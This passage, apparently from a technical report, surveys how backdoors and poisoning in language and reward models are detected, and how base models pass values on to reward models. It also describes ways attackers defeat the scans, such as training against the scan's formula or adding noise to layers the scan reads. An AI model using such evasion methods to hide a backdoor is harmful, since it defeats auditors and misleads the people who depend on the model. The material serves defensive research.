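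Suppose "the" has a salience of 9.1 in the suspect model, where the clean average is 8.8 and the spread is 0.5. Its z is 0.6, which is unremarkable. If "ledger" has a salience of only 2.6, but the clean average is 2.0 and the spread is 0.1, its z is 6. In one of Khilar's models the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the scan ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

In tests on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the scan's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar made the triggers for the SmolLM2 test after fixing the method. The scan also recovered 12 of 14 triggers when attackers avoided changing the early layers it reads.

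Two other attacks defeated the scan. In the first, the attacker left more layers untouched and then filled them with random noise or changes copied from a clean model, and the scan recovered none of 16 triggers. In the second, the attacker knew the scan's formula and added it to the training loss as a penalty. The scan then failed on all eight models, while the backdoor still worked every time and normal accuracy didn't drop. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each of those eight models, so a scan that listed the top candidate from every part would have included it. Khilar hasn't measured how many false leads such a list would produce on clean models.

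Model size is a bigger reason to doubt that Khilar's results apply to reward models. Khilar tested no model above half a billion parameters, and the leading reward models usually start from base models with 7 billion or more. Khilar also cites a different detector that uses only a model's weights, and its AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

The method can't check a raw pretrained model either, because no earlier clean version exists to subtract. It is much better suited to adapters and third-party fine-tunes. For a LoRA adapter on an official release, the change in the weights is the adapter's correction, so the scan would examine exactly what the outsider supplied.

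### Comparing internal activity with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues also start from a clean model, but they compare what happens inside the two models as they read. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, goes like this:

1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, and collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Fine-tune the clean model until its hidden states on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
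3. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts, and measure the gap that remains for each.
4. Have a person read the prompts with the largest gaps.

The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything about the suspect model except the hidden behaviour. The gap between the two models is also large on prompts that are only close to the trigger in meaning, so the method is useful to someone who doesn't know the trigger.

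One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group about obsession with a different fictional franchise scored 2.7. Neither group would have set off the backdoor, but their topics together nearly describe the trigger. The study covered eight backdoored models, and prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal.

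These results probably overstate the method's effectiveness slightly, because the researchers wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers. The method is unlikely to help anyone find a trigger that is a random string, since no other text is close to it in meaning. It also produces a ranking that a person has to interpret, and its false-alarm rate has not been measured.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to stay close to the clean one. They conclude that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor. With the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. A milder penalty looks more worrying for reward models. The group fell to 31st, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, though it also misfired on 8% of prompts without the trigger. That success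 rate might disappoint someone attacking a chatbot, but in reinforcement learning the policy writes many answers to each prompt, so a trigger that raises the score about half the time could still be well worth learning.

*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much quicker comparison for vision-language models. It shows the same 200 clean images to a suspect model and the official original, then compares how evenly each model's first language layer spreads its attention across each image. The scan flagged about 97% of 96 backdoored models and none of 96 clean ones, in about four seconds per model. When an attacker trained the model to hide the difference, the scan's average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold for a flag, and the attack success rate fell from 81% to 70%. The clean models had the same training settings as their backdoored counterparts, so the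 false-alarm rate could be higher among the more varied models people download. The scan doesn't apply to CLIP used by itself, which has no language layers of this kind.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes linear probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on generic contrasting examples that contained no information about the trigger.

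But a probe can only detect a backdoor while the backdoor is active, so someone has to supply an input containing the trigger. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring than for scanning. An attacker who knows about a particular probe could also train the model to avoid setting it off.

Identifying the trigger from internal activity is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knew the bad behaviour and wanted to find out which topic or situation set it off. Their tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, these features didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off wouldn't reliably remove it.

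### Poison without a trigger

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase to find. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,000 good examples and 10 to 50 bad ones to make them insert a chosen name or sentence into their answers whenever they did a particular task, such as writing verse. They then ran Microsoft's unmodified scanner on 18 of these models. It flagged none of them, and their median score (0.14) was slightly below that of the clean models (0.17).

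The text that the scanner extracted from each of the 18 models contained fragments of the planted content. The scanner discarded these fragments because it searches for a phrase that changes the model's answers, and these models had no such phrase. Sun and colleagues also tried the scanner on four models that did have triggers, and it caught two. Four is a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to expect 88% everywhere.

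Their own method compares the suspect model with its base model and requires only the outputs of both. It measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ on each of 141 tasks and picks the three tasks with the largest differences. It then samples both models' answers to those tasks and looks for words that appear in at least 60% of the suspect's answers and in none of the base model's. The method identified the poisoned task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models. It did better when the poisoning worked well, identifying the task for 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list of 141, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

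Access to the models' internals didn't help. Comparing hidden states with the base model's put the right task in the top three for 25 models, while comparing output probabilities did so for 73. A signal meant to show which answers contained the planted content had an AUC of 0.52, about the same as guessing. The probes' AUC was much higher, at 0.99, perhaps because a trigger switches the model into a distinctly different state, while this kind of poison becomes part of how the model does the task.

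### What the proofs rule out

No scan can catch every backdoor, and mathematicians have proved this for some kinds of network (Khilar summarises the main results). Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in certain two-layer networks that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Their proof assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe. Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to pretrained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger version for one class of deep networks, where even unlimited computing power wouldn't make the backdoor detectable. These results also limit trigger recovery, because anyone who recovers a trigger can detect the backdoor by trying it.

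All three proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. This matters because every backdoor contains a test for its trigger. The best-hidden test would work like the check on a digital signature, which is easy to run but gives no practical way to find an input that passes. An attacker who sets the weights can build such a test into the network, but one who can only supply poisoned examples has to rely on ordinary training to learn it.

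Kaneko, whose argument Khilar also describes, draws a more hopeful conclusion from this difference. Poisoning installs a trigger test by training the model to learn it, so it can only install tests that a practical procedure can learn. An auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct any test installed this way. Khilar regards the 14 recovered triggers as a practical example of this.

The argument covers attackers who plant documents on the web or slip bad examples into a dataset. It doesn't cover those who can change the weights directly, such as a dishonest developer or re-uploader, or the AI agents that Dabholkar and colleagues used to edit weights. It also implies only that a scanner could work, not that any existing one will. None of the three impossibility proofs covers a large language model.

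Other theoretical results that Khilar cites suggest that rare phrases are the hardest triggers to find. A backdoor is easier to detect the more often it changes the model's behaviour, and it reduces the model's ordinary performance more when text resembling the trigger is common in normal data. Training on preference pairs is also least likely to disturb a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Before the reward head goes on

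Replacing the output head removes the model's ability to write text, and with it several of these scans.

| Scan | What it needs besides the suspect model | Does it need text output? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Nothing | Yes |
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | A known bad behaviour and a way to measure it | Yes |
| Task comparison (Sun and colleagues) | The base model and a list of tasks | Yes |
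| Image attention (Ge and colleagues) | The official original and 200 clean images | Yes, as published |
| Weight reading (Khilar) | The trusted base and several clean fine-tunes | No |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean public model and ordinary prompts | No |
| Probes | Examples to train the probe, and an input that fires the backdoor | No |

A team building a new reward model should therefore run the text-based scans on the base model before replacing its output head with a reward head. A judge model keeps its output head, so its owner can run them at any time. The company that took over Tern-RM already has a reward head, but it can download the official base model with its original output head and scan that. This scan would not cover the contractor's adapter, which the company would have to check by reading its weights or matching activations. Nobody has reported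 trying either method on a reward model.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) points out that fine-tuning itself can trigger a dormant backdoor, which is a reason to scan again after reward training. The team can then repeat the scans that don't need text and also search for phrases that change the reward model's scores.

The scan should also use the copy that the servers will run, because some backdoors appear only after compression. Hardware can matter even when the number format is the same. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrated a model whose files had identical hashes on two machines but that ran an unrequested command on only one of them. When a scan reads the weights, the clean models used for comparison would presumably need the same compression as the suspect model, or differences caused by rounding could look suspicious.

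### How much a flag or a pass is worth

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which sounds like a false-alarm rate of zero. But 13 is a small number. If the true rate were about 21%, all 13 clean models would still pass about 5% of the time. The usual 95% upper limit after n clean results is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n once n is large. For n = 13, it comes to 21%.

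If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner catches 88% of them, then among 100,000 models it will flag 88 of the 100 that have one. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor then depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate among the other 99,900.

| True false-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.4% |
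| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |

The top row shows the worst case that the 13 results allow, and the real false-alarm rate may be much lower. But showing that it is below 0.1% would require scanning about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The 96 clean models in the image-attention study only lower the limit to about 3%.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, because nobody knows how many public models have backdoors in their weights. It should also change with the circumstances. For a re-upload from an unknown account with unexplained changes to its template, a team might reasonably start from 1 in 10. A flagged model would then have a 32% chance of containing a backdoor, even at the worst false-alarm rate.

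Each flag from this scanner comes with a candidate phrase, so the team can easily check it by adding the phrase to a few hundred new prompts and reading the answers. If the model starts insulting people or writing insecure code, the base rate hardly matters any more. If its answers only become more alike, as happened with the phrase about becoming a doctor, the flag is probably a false alarm.

A pass also lowers the chance of a backdoor, from 1 in 1,000 to between 1 in 6,600 and 1 in 8,300, depending on the false-alarm rate. These figures hold only if the scanner catches 88% of the backdoors that occur in practice. The scanner caught none of 18 cases of poison like that of Sun and colleagues, so for that kind a pass would leave the chance at about 1 in 1,000.

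## Measuring the values a base model passes on

A base model with no backdoor can still bias a reward model's scores through the preferences it passes on, and a scan for triggers won't detect this. Inherited preferences are in one respect easier to study than backdoors, because a researcher can build reward models on two different base models, score the same answers with both, and see where they disagree. Christian and colleagues did this in a 2026 paper, which provides the most direct evidence so far that reward models inherit values from their base models.

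### Scoring every one-word answer

The method comes from an earlier paper by largely the same team. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then sorted each model's tokens by score, a method they call exhaustive token search. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

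Researchers don't have to choose the answers in advance, so the search can reveal preferences they didn't think to test for. It also ranks the answers, and these ranks can be compared between reward models even though the raw scores can't. However, every answer is a single token, and many tokens are word fragments, emoji or scraps of code.

Two small reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one built on Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to variants of "love", followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model ranked mostly slurs and words for violence lowest, while the Llama-based model ranked mostly fragments of computer code lowest. The developer trained both on the same preference data, so the data can't easily explain the difference.

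The evidence across all ten models was weaker than for that one pair. On its own, a shared base model explained 27% of the variation in how closely two models' rankings agreed. When Christian and colleagues added developer, size and position on the RewardBench leaderboard to the regression, leaderboard position accounted for most of the effect, and the base model's share was no longer significant at the 5% level. Ten models are too few to separate these factors. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th on the leaderboard, while none of the Llama-based models had more than 8 billion.

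The same search gave another sign that reward models may inherit traits from their base models. Most of the reward models gave higher scores to common English words, and not only because common words tend to be pleasant. For "the worst thing ever", eight of the ten still scored common words higher after the researchers adjusted for each word's emotional tone. People who label preference pairs have no obvious reason to favour common words, but a model trained to predict the next word learns to give them higher probabilities. The researchers therefore suspect that some of the base model's word statistics carry over into the reward scores.

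### Agency and communion

In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues replaced impressions of word lists with a measurement based on two psychology dictionaries, in which experts had sorted words by the values they express. One covers agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "ability", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The other covers the moral concerns of authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

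They then wrote 54 prompts, 27 asking for the best thing and 27 for the worst, and ranked the dictionary words as answers in the same ten reward models. (They used only the dictionary words because each one needs its own pass through the model. A full search with 54 prompts would take nearly 14 million passes for a single Gemma-based model.)

In response to a prompt for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt was for the worst thing. The reversal matters because a reward model that simply scored agency words highly would rank them highly for both prompts, whereas one that treats agency as good should rank them low among the worst things.

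The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 in Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the results followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Llama result would lean further toward agency than a randomly chosen Gemma result about 61% of the time. The two groups overlap too much for anyone to reliably identify a reward model's base from one prompt.

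The difference was clearer among the top-scoring words, which matter most when a policy is trained to maximize the score. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. Both groups gave high scores to words about love and friendship, but only the Llama-based models also put words like "freedom" and "opportunity" near the top.

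The results for the five moral concerns are harder to interpret. On prompts about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. On prompts about the worst thing, only the difference for care words clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity words had the same direction on both kinds of prompt, which looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than a moral preference.

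### Finding the same difference in the base models

If reward models inherit these preferences, the base models should have them before any preference training. Christian and colleagues tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They gave both models the 54 prompts and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability each model assigned them as the next word.

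The pattern matched the one in the reward models. Llama ranked agency nouns higher as the best thing, Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the order flipped for the worst thing. The raw pretrained versions showed the same pattern, so instruction tuning can't have created it.

This makes pretraining the likely source of the preference, but it doesn't explain how the preference reaches the reward score. A base model calculates the probability of "freedom" from the hidden state just before the word, while a reward head calculates its score from a hidden state after it, so the probability and the score need not agree. Christian and colleagues say that finding the route will require studying the networks' internal workings.

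### Treating the difference between two models as a reward

They also compared the base models over their whole shared vocabulary, using a likelihood-based reward. Suppose that reinforcement learning had turned model 1 into model 2. Taking logarithms in the tilted-policy formula and solving for the reward then gives

r(x,y) = (1/β) · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is a constant for each prompt. The published paper has β in front of the logarithm where this calculation gives 1/β. With β = 20, that would make the scores 400 times too large, but it wouldn't change which answer ranks above which.

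For almost any two models, there is some reward that would turn model 1 into model 2. This implicit reward describes how their preferences differ, even when neither model was trained from the other, as with Gemma and Llama. Up to an additive constant, it is positive for answers that are more probable under model 2 than under model 1.

In practice the raw log-ratio is dominated by junk. A token that one model would produce once in a million replies and the other once in a billion has an enormous ratio, though neither model would ever noticeably use it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for the probability under model 1 and q for the probability under model 2,

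mixture-weighted score = 0.5 · (p + q) · (log q − log p).

| Token | p | q | log q − log p | Average probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible answer | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.79 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Junk | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 6.91 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000035 |

The junk token has nearly four times the log-ratio of the plausible answer, but its score is close to zero. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of each score, so it doesn't matter which model comes first.

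Researchers tested eight candidate formulas on a small Gemma model that they had trained to favour ten authority words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The mixture-weighted score ranked all ten words in its top ten, and in a breakdown by moral concern it was above zero only for the authority words. Another formula recovered the words equally well, but its ranking depended on which model came first in the comparison.

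A comparison of Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B scored the 85,517 tokens they share, with positive scores meaning that Llama preferred the token. "Freedom" came first at 0.50, and "Love" came second from last at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models up to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models up to 27 billion, and the gap tended to widen as the models grew.

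The rest of the list is harder to interpret. "Friend" ranked sixth on Llama's side, though it is hardly an agency word, and several of the highest-ranked tokens were fragments such as "Un" and "Cur". "Un" might be the start of "Understanding" or "Unconditional love", and a score for the first token can't distinguish them.

The weighting can also hide differences that matter when choosing a base model. An answer that neither base model would write gets a score near zero, but a reward model still has to score that answer if a policy writes it. Razin et al. (2026) also found, in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, that rewards calculated from a model's own probabilities depend more on surface wording than rewards from a reward head do, and generalise worse. The mixture-weighted score is therefore better for suggesting what to test than for predicting how a finished reward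 model will behave.

### How much preference training changes

The ten public reward models differ in size, data and training method as well as in base model. To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs, settings and number of passes. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and ran the full token search on each copy.

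With the Skywork collection of 77,000 pairs, the gap in agency and communion was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and then stopped narrowing. By step 4,000 of 9,578, the Llama-based model put about 88% of token pairs in the same order as it would at the end of training, and the Gemma-based model about 93%. (These percentages are calculated from the paper's rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.85.) Most of the reordering from preference training therefore happened before the halfway point.

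The changes that did happen brought the two models closer together. In the Gemma-based model, the score for "choice" rose and the scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model, the scores for "families" and "marriages" rose and those for "accuracy" and "decision" fell. Preference data evidently can correct an inherited preference, but it is unclear how much of it a team needs.

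| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 (Unified Feedback) | Open |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrower than at the start, but open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Largely mitigated |
| Qwen and Llama | 77,000 or 106,000 | Open |
| Llama and Gemma, with a regulariser | Over 630,000, then Skywork | Open and large |

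Christian and colleagues conclude that it took about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that the amount of data mattered more than which collection it came from. This threshold is rough because each data size seems to have been tested with only one training run per base model, and the published curves cover only the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

This result also doesn't carry over to other base models. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct preferred communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma. This preference didn't shrink during training on the Skywork pairs and may have grown, and it remained after 106,000 pairs. The researchers call this part exploratory. Inherited preferences may also be odd. At the end of training, the Qwen-based model's top answer when asked for the greatest thing ever was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY",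 which appears in capitals in the legal notices of many software files.

Another group, Yang and colleagues, published the reward models in the 630,000-pair case. Their method keeps the base model's output head during training and adds a regulariser, a penalty that preserves the model's ability to write text. That could easily preserve its preferences as well, but nobody has trained the same models on the same data without the regulariser, so how much it contributes is unknown. The "love" and "freedom" pair from the 2025 paper are two of these models, and a third is also among the ten in the main comparison. The most quotable example of inheritance may therefore come from a method that makes inheritance unusually strong.

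Large developers use far more data than these experiments did, sometimes millions of preference pairs. At that scale the gap between Llama and Gemma might disappear, though the Qwen result is a reason not to assume it will. A small team that trains on 20,000 or 50,000 pairs of its own is well within the range where the base model's preferences persisted.

### From one word to a whole answer

People rarely ask a chatbot for the greatest thing ever in one word. Christian and colleagues (2025) also used an optimisation method from jailbreak research to search for high-scoring answers several tokens long. They found the same broad patterns, which is some evidence that the results aren't peculiar to single words. But the strings that maximise a score needn't resemble anything a policy would write. The score of a 300-word answer can also depend on much more, such as whether the answer is correct,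 so a preference about values might matter less. It might matter most when two answers are equally good in other respects.

The controlled runs used models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, trained with LoRA. The ten public reward models have up to 27 billion, and the gap between the base models grew with size, so there is no sign that larger models are free of the problem. A controlled run with a large base model, or one with full fine-tuning, is still missing.

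Agency and communion are only two dimensions, and Christian and colleagues chose to follow them because the models differed clearly on both. Differences in other values might fade sooner or last longer. The method also detects only differences between models, so if Llama and Gemma had both learned the same slant from similar web text, the comparison would show no gap. Closing the gap between two reward models also doesn't mean that either matches the preferences of the people who labelled the data.

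They didn't train policies on these reward models either. They expect the top-scoring words to influence a policy most because this follows from the formula for the trained policy, but they didn't measure the effect.

### What happens in trained policies

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures how policies balance honesty against kindness, using a test from a study of politeness in people. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it out of five stars, and the policy picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight the policy put on conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing honest or kind.

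The experiment covered eight policies, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), two preference datasets and two training methods. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. A dataset that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions led to more weight on information, but the starting model mattered more. The policies that began as Qwen put more weight on information throughout, and the two families didn't converge.

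The timing closely resembles what Christian and colleagues saw in reward models, and each team cites the other, but this study looked at policies. Half of the policies were trained by reinforcement learning, all with the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3. The other half were trained directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The lasting difference between the Qwen and Llama policies must therefore come from the policies' own starting points, not the choice of reward model.

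One measurement, by contrast, showed little effect of the starting model after reinforcement learning. The researchers estimated what balance of honesty and kindness each policy tried to project, on a scale where 1 means pure information. All four policies ended near 0.7 under reinforcement learning, while under direct training the Qwen policies went almost to 1 and the Llama policies stayed lower. The shared reward model may have made the four policies converge under reinforcement learning. Testing this would require varying the base models of the policy and the reward model separately, and this experiment varied only the policy's.

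### Political and national slant

No study seems to have followed a political preference from a base model into a reward model, as Christian and colleagues did for agency and communion. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) came closest in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models from base Pythia models of three sizes on each of four datasets of true and false statements, after removing the few examples with political content. They scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matched topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset.

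Since the training data contained almost no politics, the slant had to come from somewhere else. To check whether left-leaning statements shared a style with true ones, the researchers tested whether a crude model that counts short word sequences would lean the same way. It did for one dataset but not for the other three. They suggest that the models may have picked up political associations in pretraining, but leave the question open. They didn't measure the leanings of the Pythia base models or repeat the training with another model family, so the result is consistent with the slant being inherited from the base models but doesn't establish it.

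Earlier work had shown that pretrained models differ politically. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) found that models in the BERT family were generally more socially conservative than GPT models, and that such leanings carried over into classifiers built on them. More recent studies attribute more of a model's political leaning to what happens after pretraining. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that base models were close to the political centre and that instruction tuning moved them clearly to the left.

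Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found much the same for national slant. They tested seven open models, each in a base and a chat version, on disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft. The model had to pick the country that acted more justifiably and, separately, the one that acted less justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out.

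Six of the seven raw models were close to neutral about China. The raw Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, scored −0.15 in log-odds, where 0 is neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Later training moved the model toward favouring its maker's country or region in six of the seven families, though a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. The raw models may also have had preferences that a forced choice didn't reveal.

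This matters for reward models because developers usually build them on the instruction-tuned version rather than the raw one. Malik and colleagues built some of their reward models on the same Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. It is unknown whether those reward models favour China, and training on preference pairs could have weakened the slant or left it unchanged. The result applies more directly to a judge model, which keeps the output head, and a careful prompt only partly solves the problem. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference on one form of the question fell from 3.09 to 1.37, which is still odds of about 4 to 1.

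A developer's nationality is not a reliable guide to its model's slant. *PowerBench* (2026) tested how 24 models respond to requests that would shift power between countries. American and Chinese models leaned the same way between the US and China for every type of request, although the researchers had expected any bias to follow the developer's country.

These findings don't contradict those of Christian and colleagues, who found their difference in the raw models. Some preferences may come mostly from pretraining and others mostly from instruction tuning. A team worried about a particular value has to test the exact checkpoint it plans to use, because reading about the model family can't settle the matter.

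### Comparing two candidate base models

Suppose that the company behind Tern-RM has to retrain it and is considering a second base model of similar size. A reasonable comparison would take a few days and could go like this:

1. Write down the values that matter for the product before looking at any scores. For customer service, one might be the balance between sympathising with customers and telling them what they can do. Write several hundred pairs of answers that are equally correct and equally long but differ on that point, and have staff choose between them without knowing what the test is for.
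2. Fix the exact instruction-tuned checkpoints, and download the raw versions too if they are public. A difference that appears only in the tuned versions probably comes from the tuning.
3. Compare the two models' probabilities for one-word answers to a few dozen prompts, about good service as well as good things in general. Calculate the mixture-weighted score for every token they share, and read the top and bottom 50. This takes one pass per prompt and model, so it costs almost nothing, and it may suggest further pairs for step 1.
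4. Train small reward models from both bases on the same preference pairs with the same settings. Use at least two random seeds for each, to see how much the results vary by chance. If possible, repeat everything with a second preference dataset.
5. Score the pairs from step 1 with all of the reward models, and count how often each prefers the sympathetic answer. Use these counts, not the raw scores.
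6. Train again with several times as much data, and see whether the difference between the bases shrinks.

The second dataset in step 4 is based on a design from *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), which used it to find the origin of reasoning biases in language models. If the preference stays the same for a given base model when the data change, the base is the likely source. Switching to another base won't help if the preference changes with the data.

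A team whose product deals with contested subjects could add opinion surveys to step 5. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) scored each possible answer to a survey question with a reward model, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with how different groups of people had answered. The human answers provide a standard that doesn't depend on either candidate.

The company might get results like these from 400 pairs, with two seeds for each base:

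| | Sympathetic answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Staff | 52% |
| Reward models on the current base | 62% and 64% |
| Reward models on the alternative base | 49% and 51% |

The two bases differ by 13 percentage points on average, while runs from the same base with different seeds differ by only 2. With 400 pairs, the sampling error of each figure is about 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the bases. The staff's choices show which base is closer to what the company wants. Without them, the company would know only that the bases differ, and if both had come out at 63%, it would have seen no difference and missed a shared bias.

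Step 6 then shows whether the current base is worth keeping. If quadrupling the data lowers its figure from 63% to 55%, buying more labels might be cheaper than switching models. If the figure stays at 62%, as happened with Qwen's preference for communion, more pairs of the same kind probably won't help, and the company should either switch models or change how it trains.

The alternative base could be worse at judging whether an answer is correct, which might well matter more than the answer's tone in customer service. The company also hasn't run the checks on origin and triggers that it has done on the current base.

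## Training choices that reduce what is passed on

Switching to another base model replaces one developer's possible faults with another's. A team can also combine reward models built on several bases, average its model's weights with those of related models, try to remove a backdoor from the weights, or start from a base whose training data anyone can inspect. More preference pairs and clean fine-tuning sometimes help, but neither is reliable. Most of the evidence comes from judge models, chat models and classifiers rather than reward models, with the main exception being some older work on reward model ensembles.

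### Reward models from separate pretraining runs

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. If the members make different mistakes, a policy can't do well by exploiting only one of them. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether the members should come from different base models. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes. The versions differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text each one saw. They then trained five reward models from each version to compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members didn't.

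Ensembles of reward models chose better summaries when their members were pretrained separately. With the largest reward models, the summary that a separately pretrained ensemble picked from many candidates beat an ordinary summary 90% of the time, as judged by a bigger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and averaged 85.3% for single reward models. Reward models from the same pretraining run also tended to give overly high scores to the answers that the others scored highest, which suggests that some of their errors came from the pretrained model they shared.

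But in every ensemble, all the members still shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. These shared errors aren't very surprising, because the members had learned from the same preference pairs and the same kind of web text.

### Whether different model families still share errors

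*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

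Researchers often convert this overlap into an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families and found a correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; if they had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made the same calculation for preference pairs, and *SynthAVE* (2026) did so for labels on shopping data.

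| Study | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9, from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10, from five open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The benefit of using a different model family is less clear. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern on one preference dataset and the opposite on another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect among 15 small models that estimated quantities.

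Mixing strong and weak models did more to make judges' errors independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier judges and small open judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges but raised majority-vote accuracy only from 90% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

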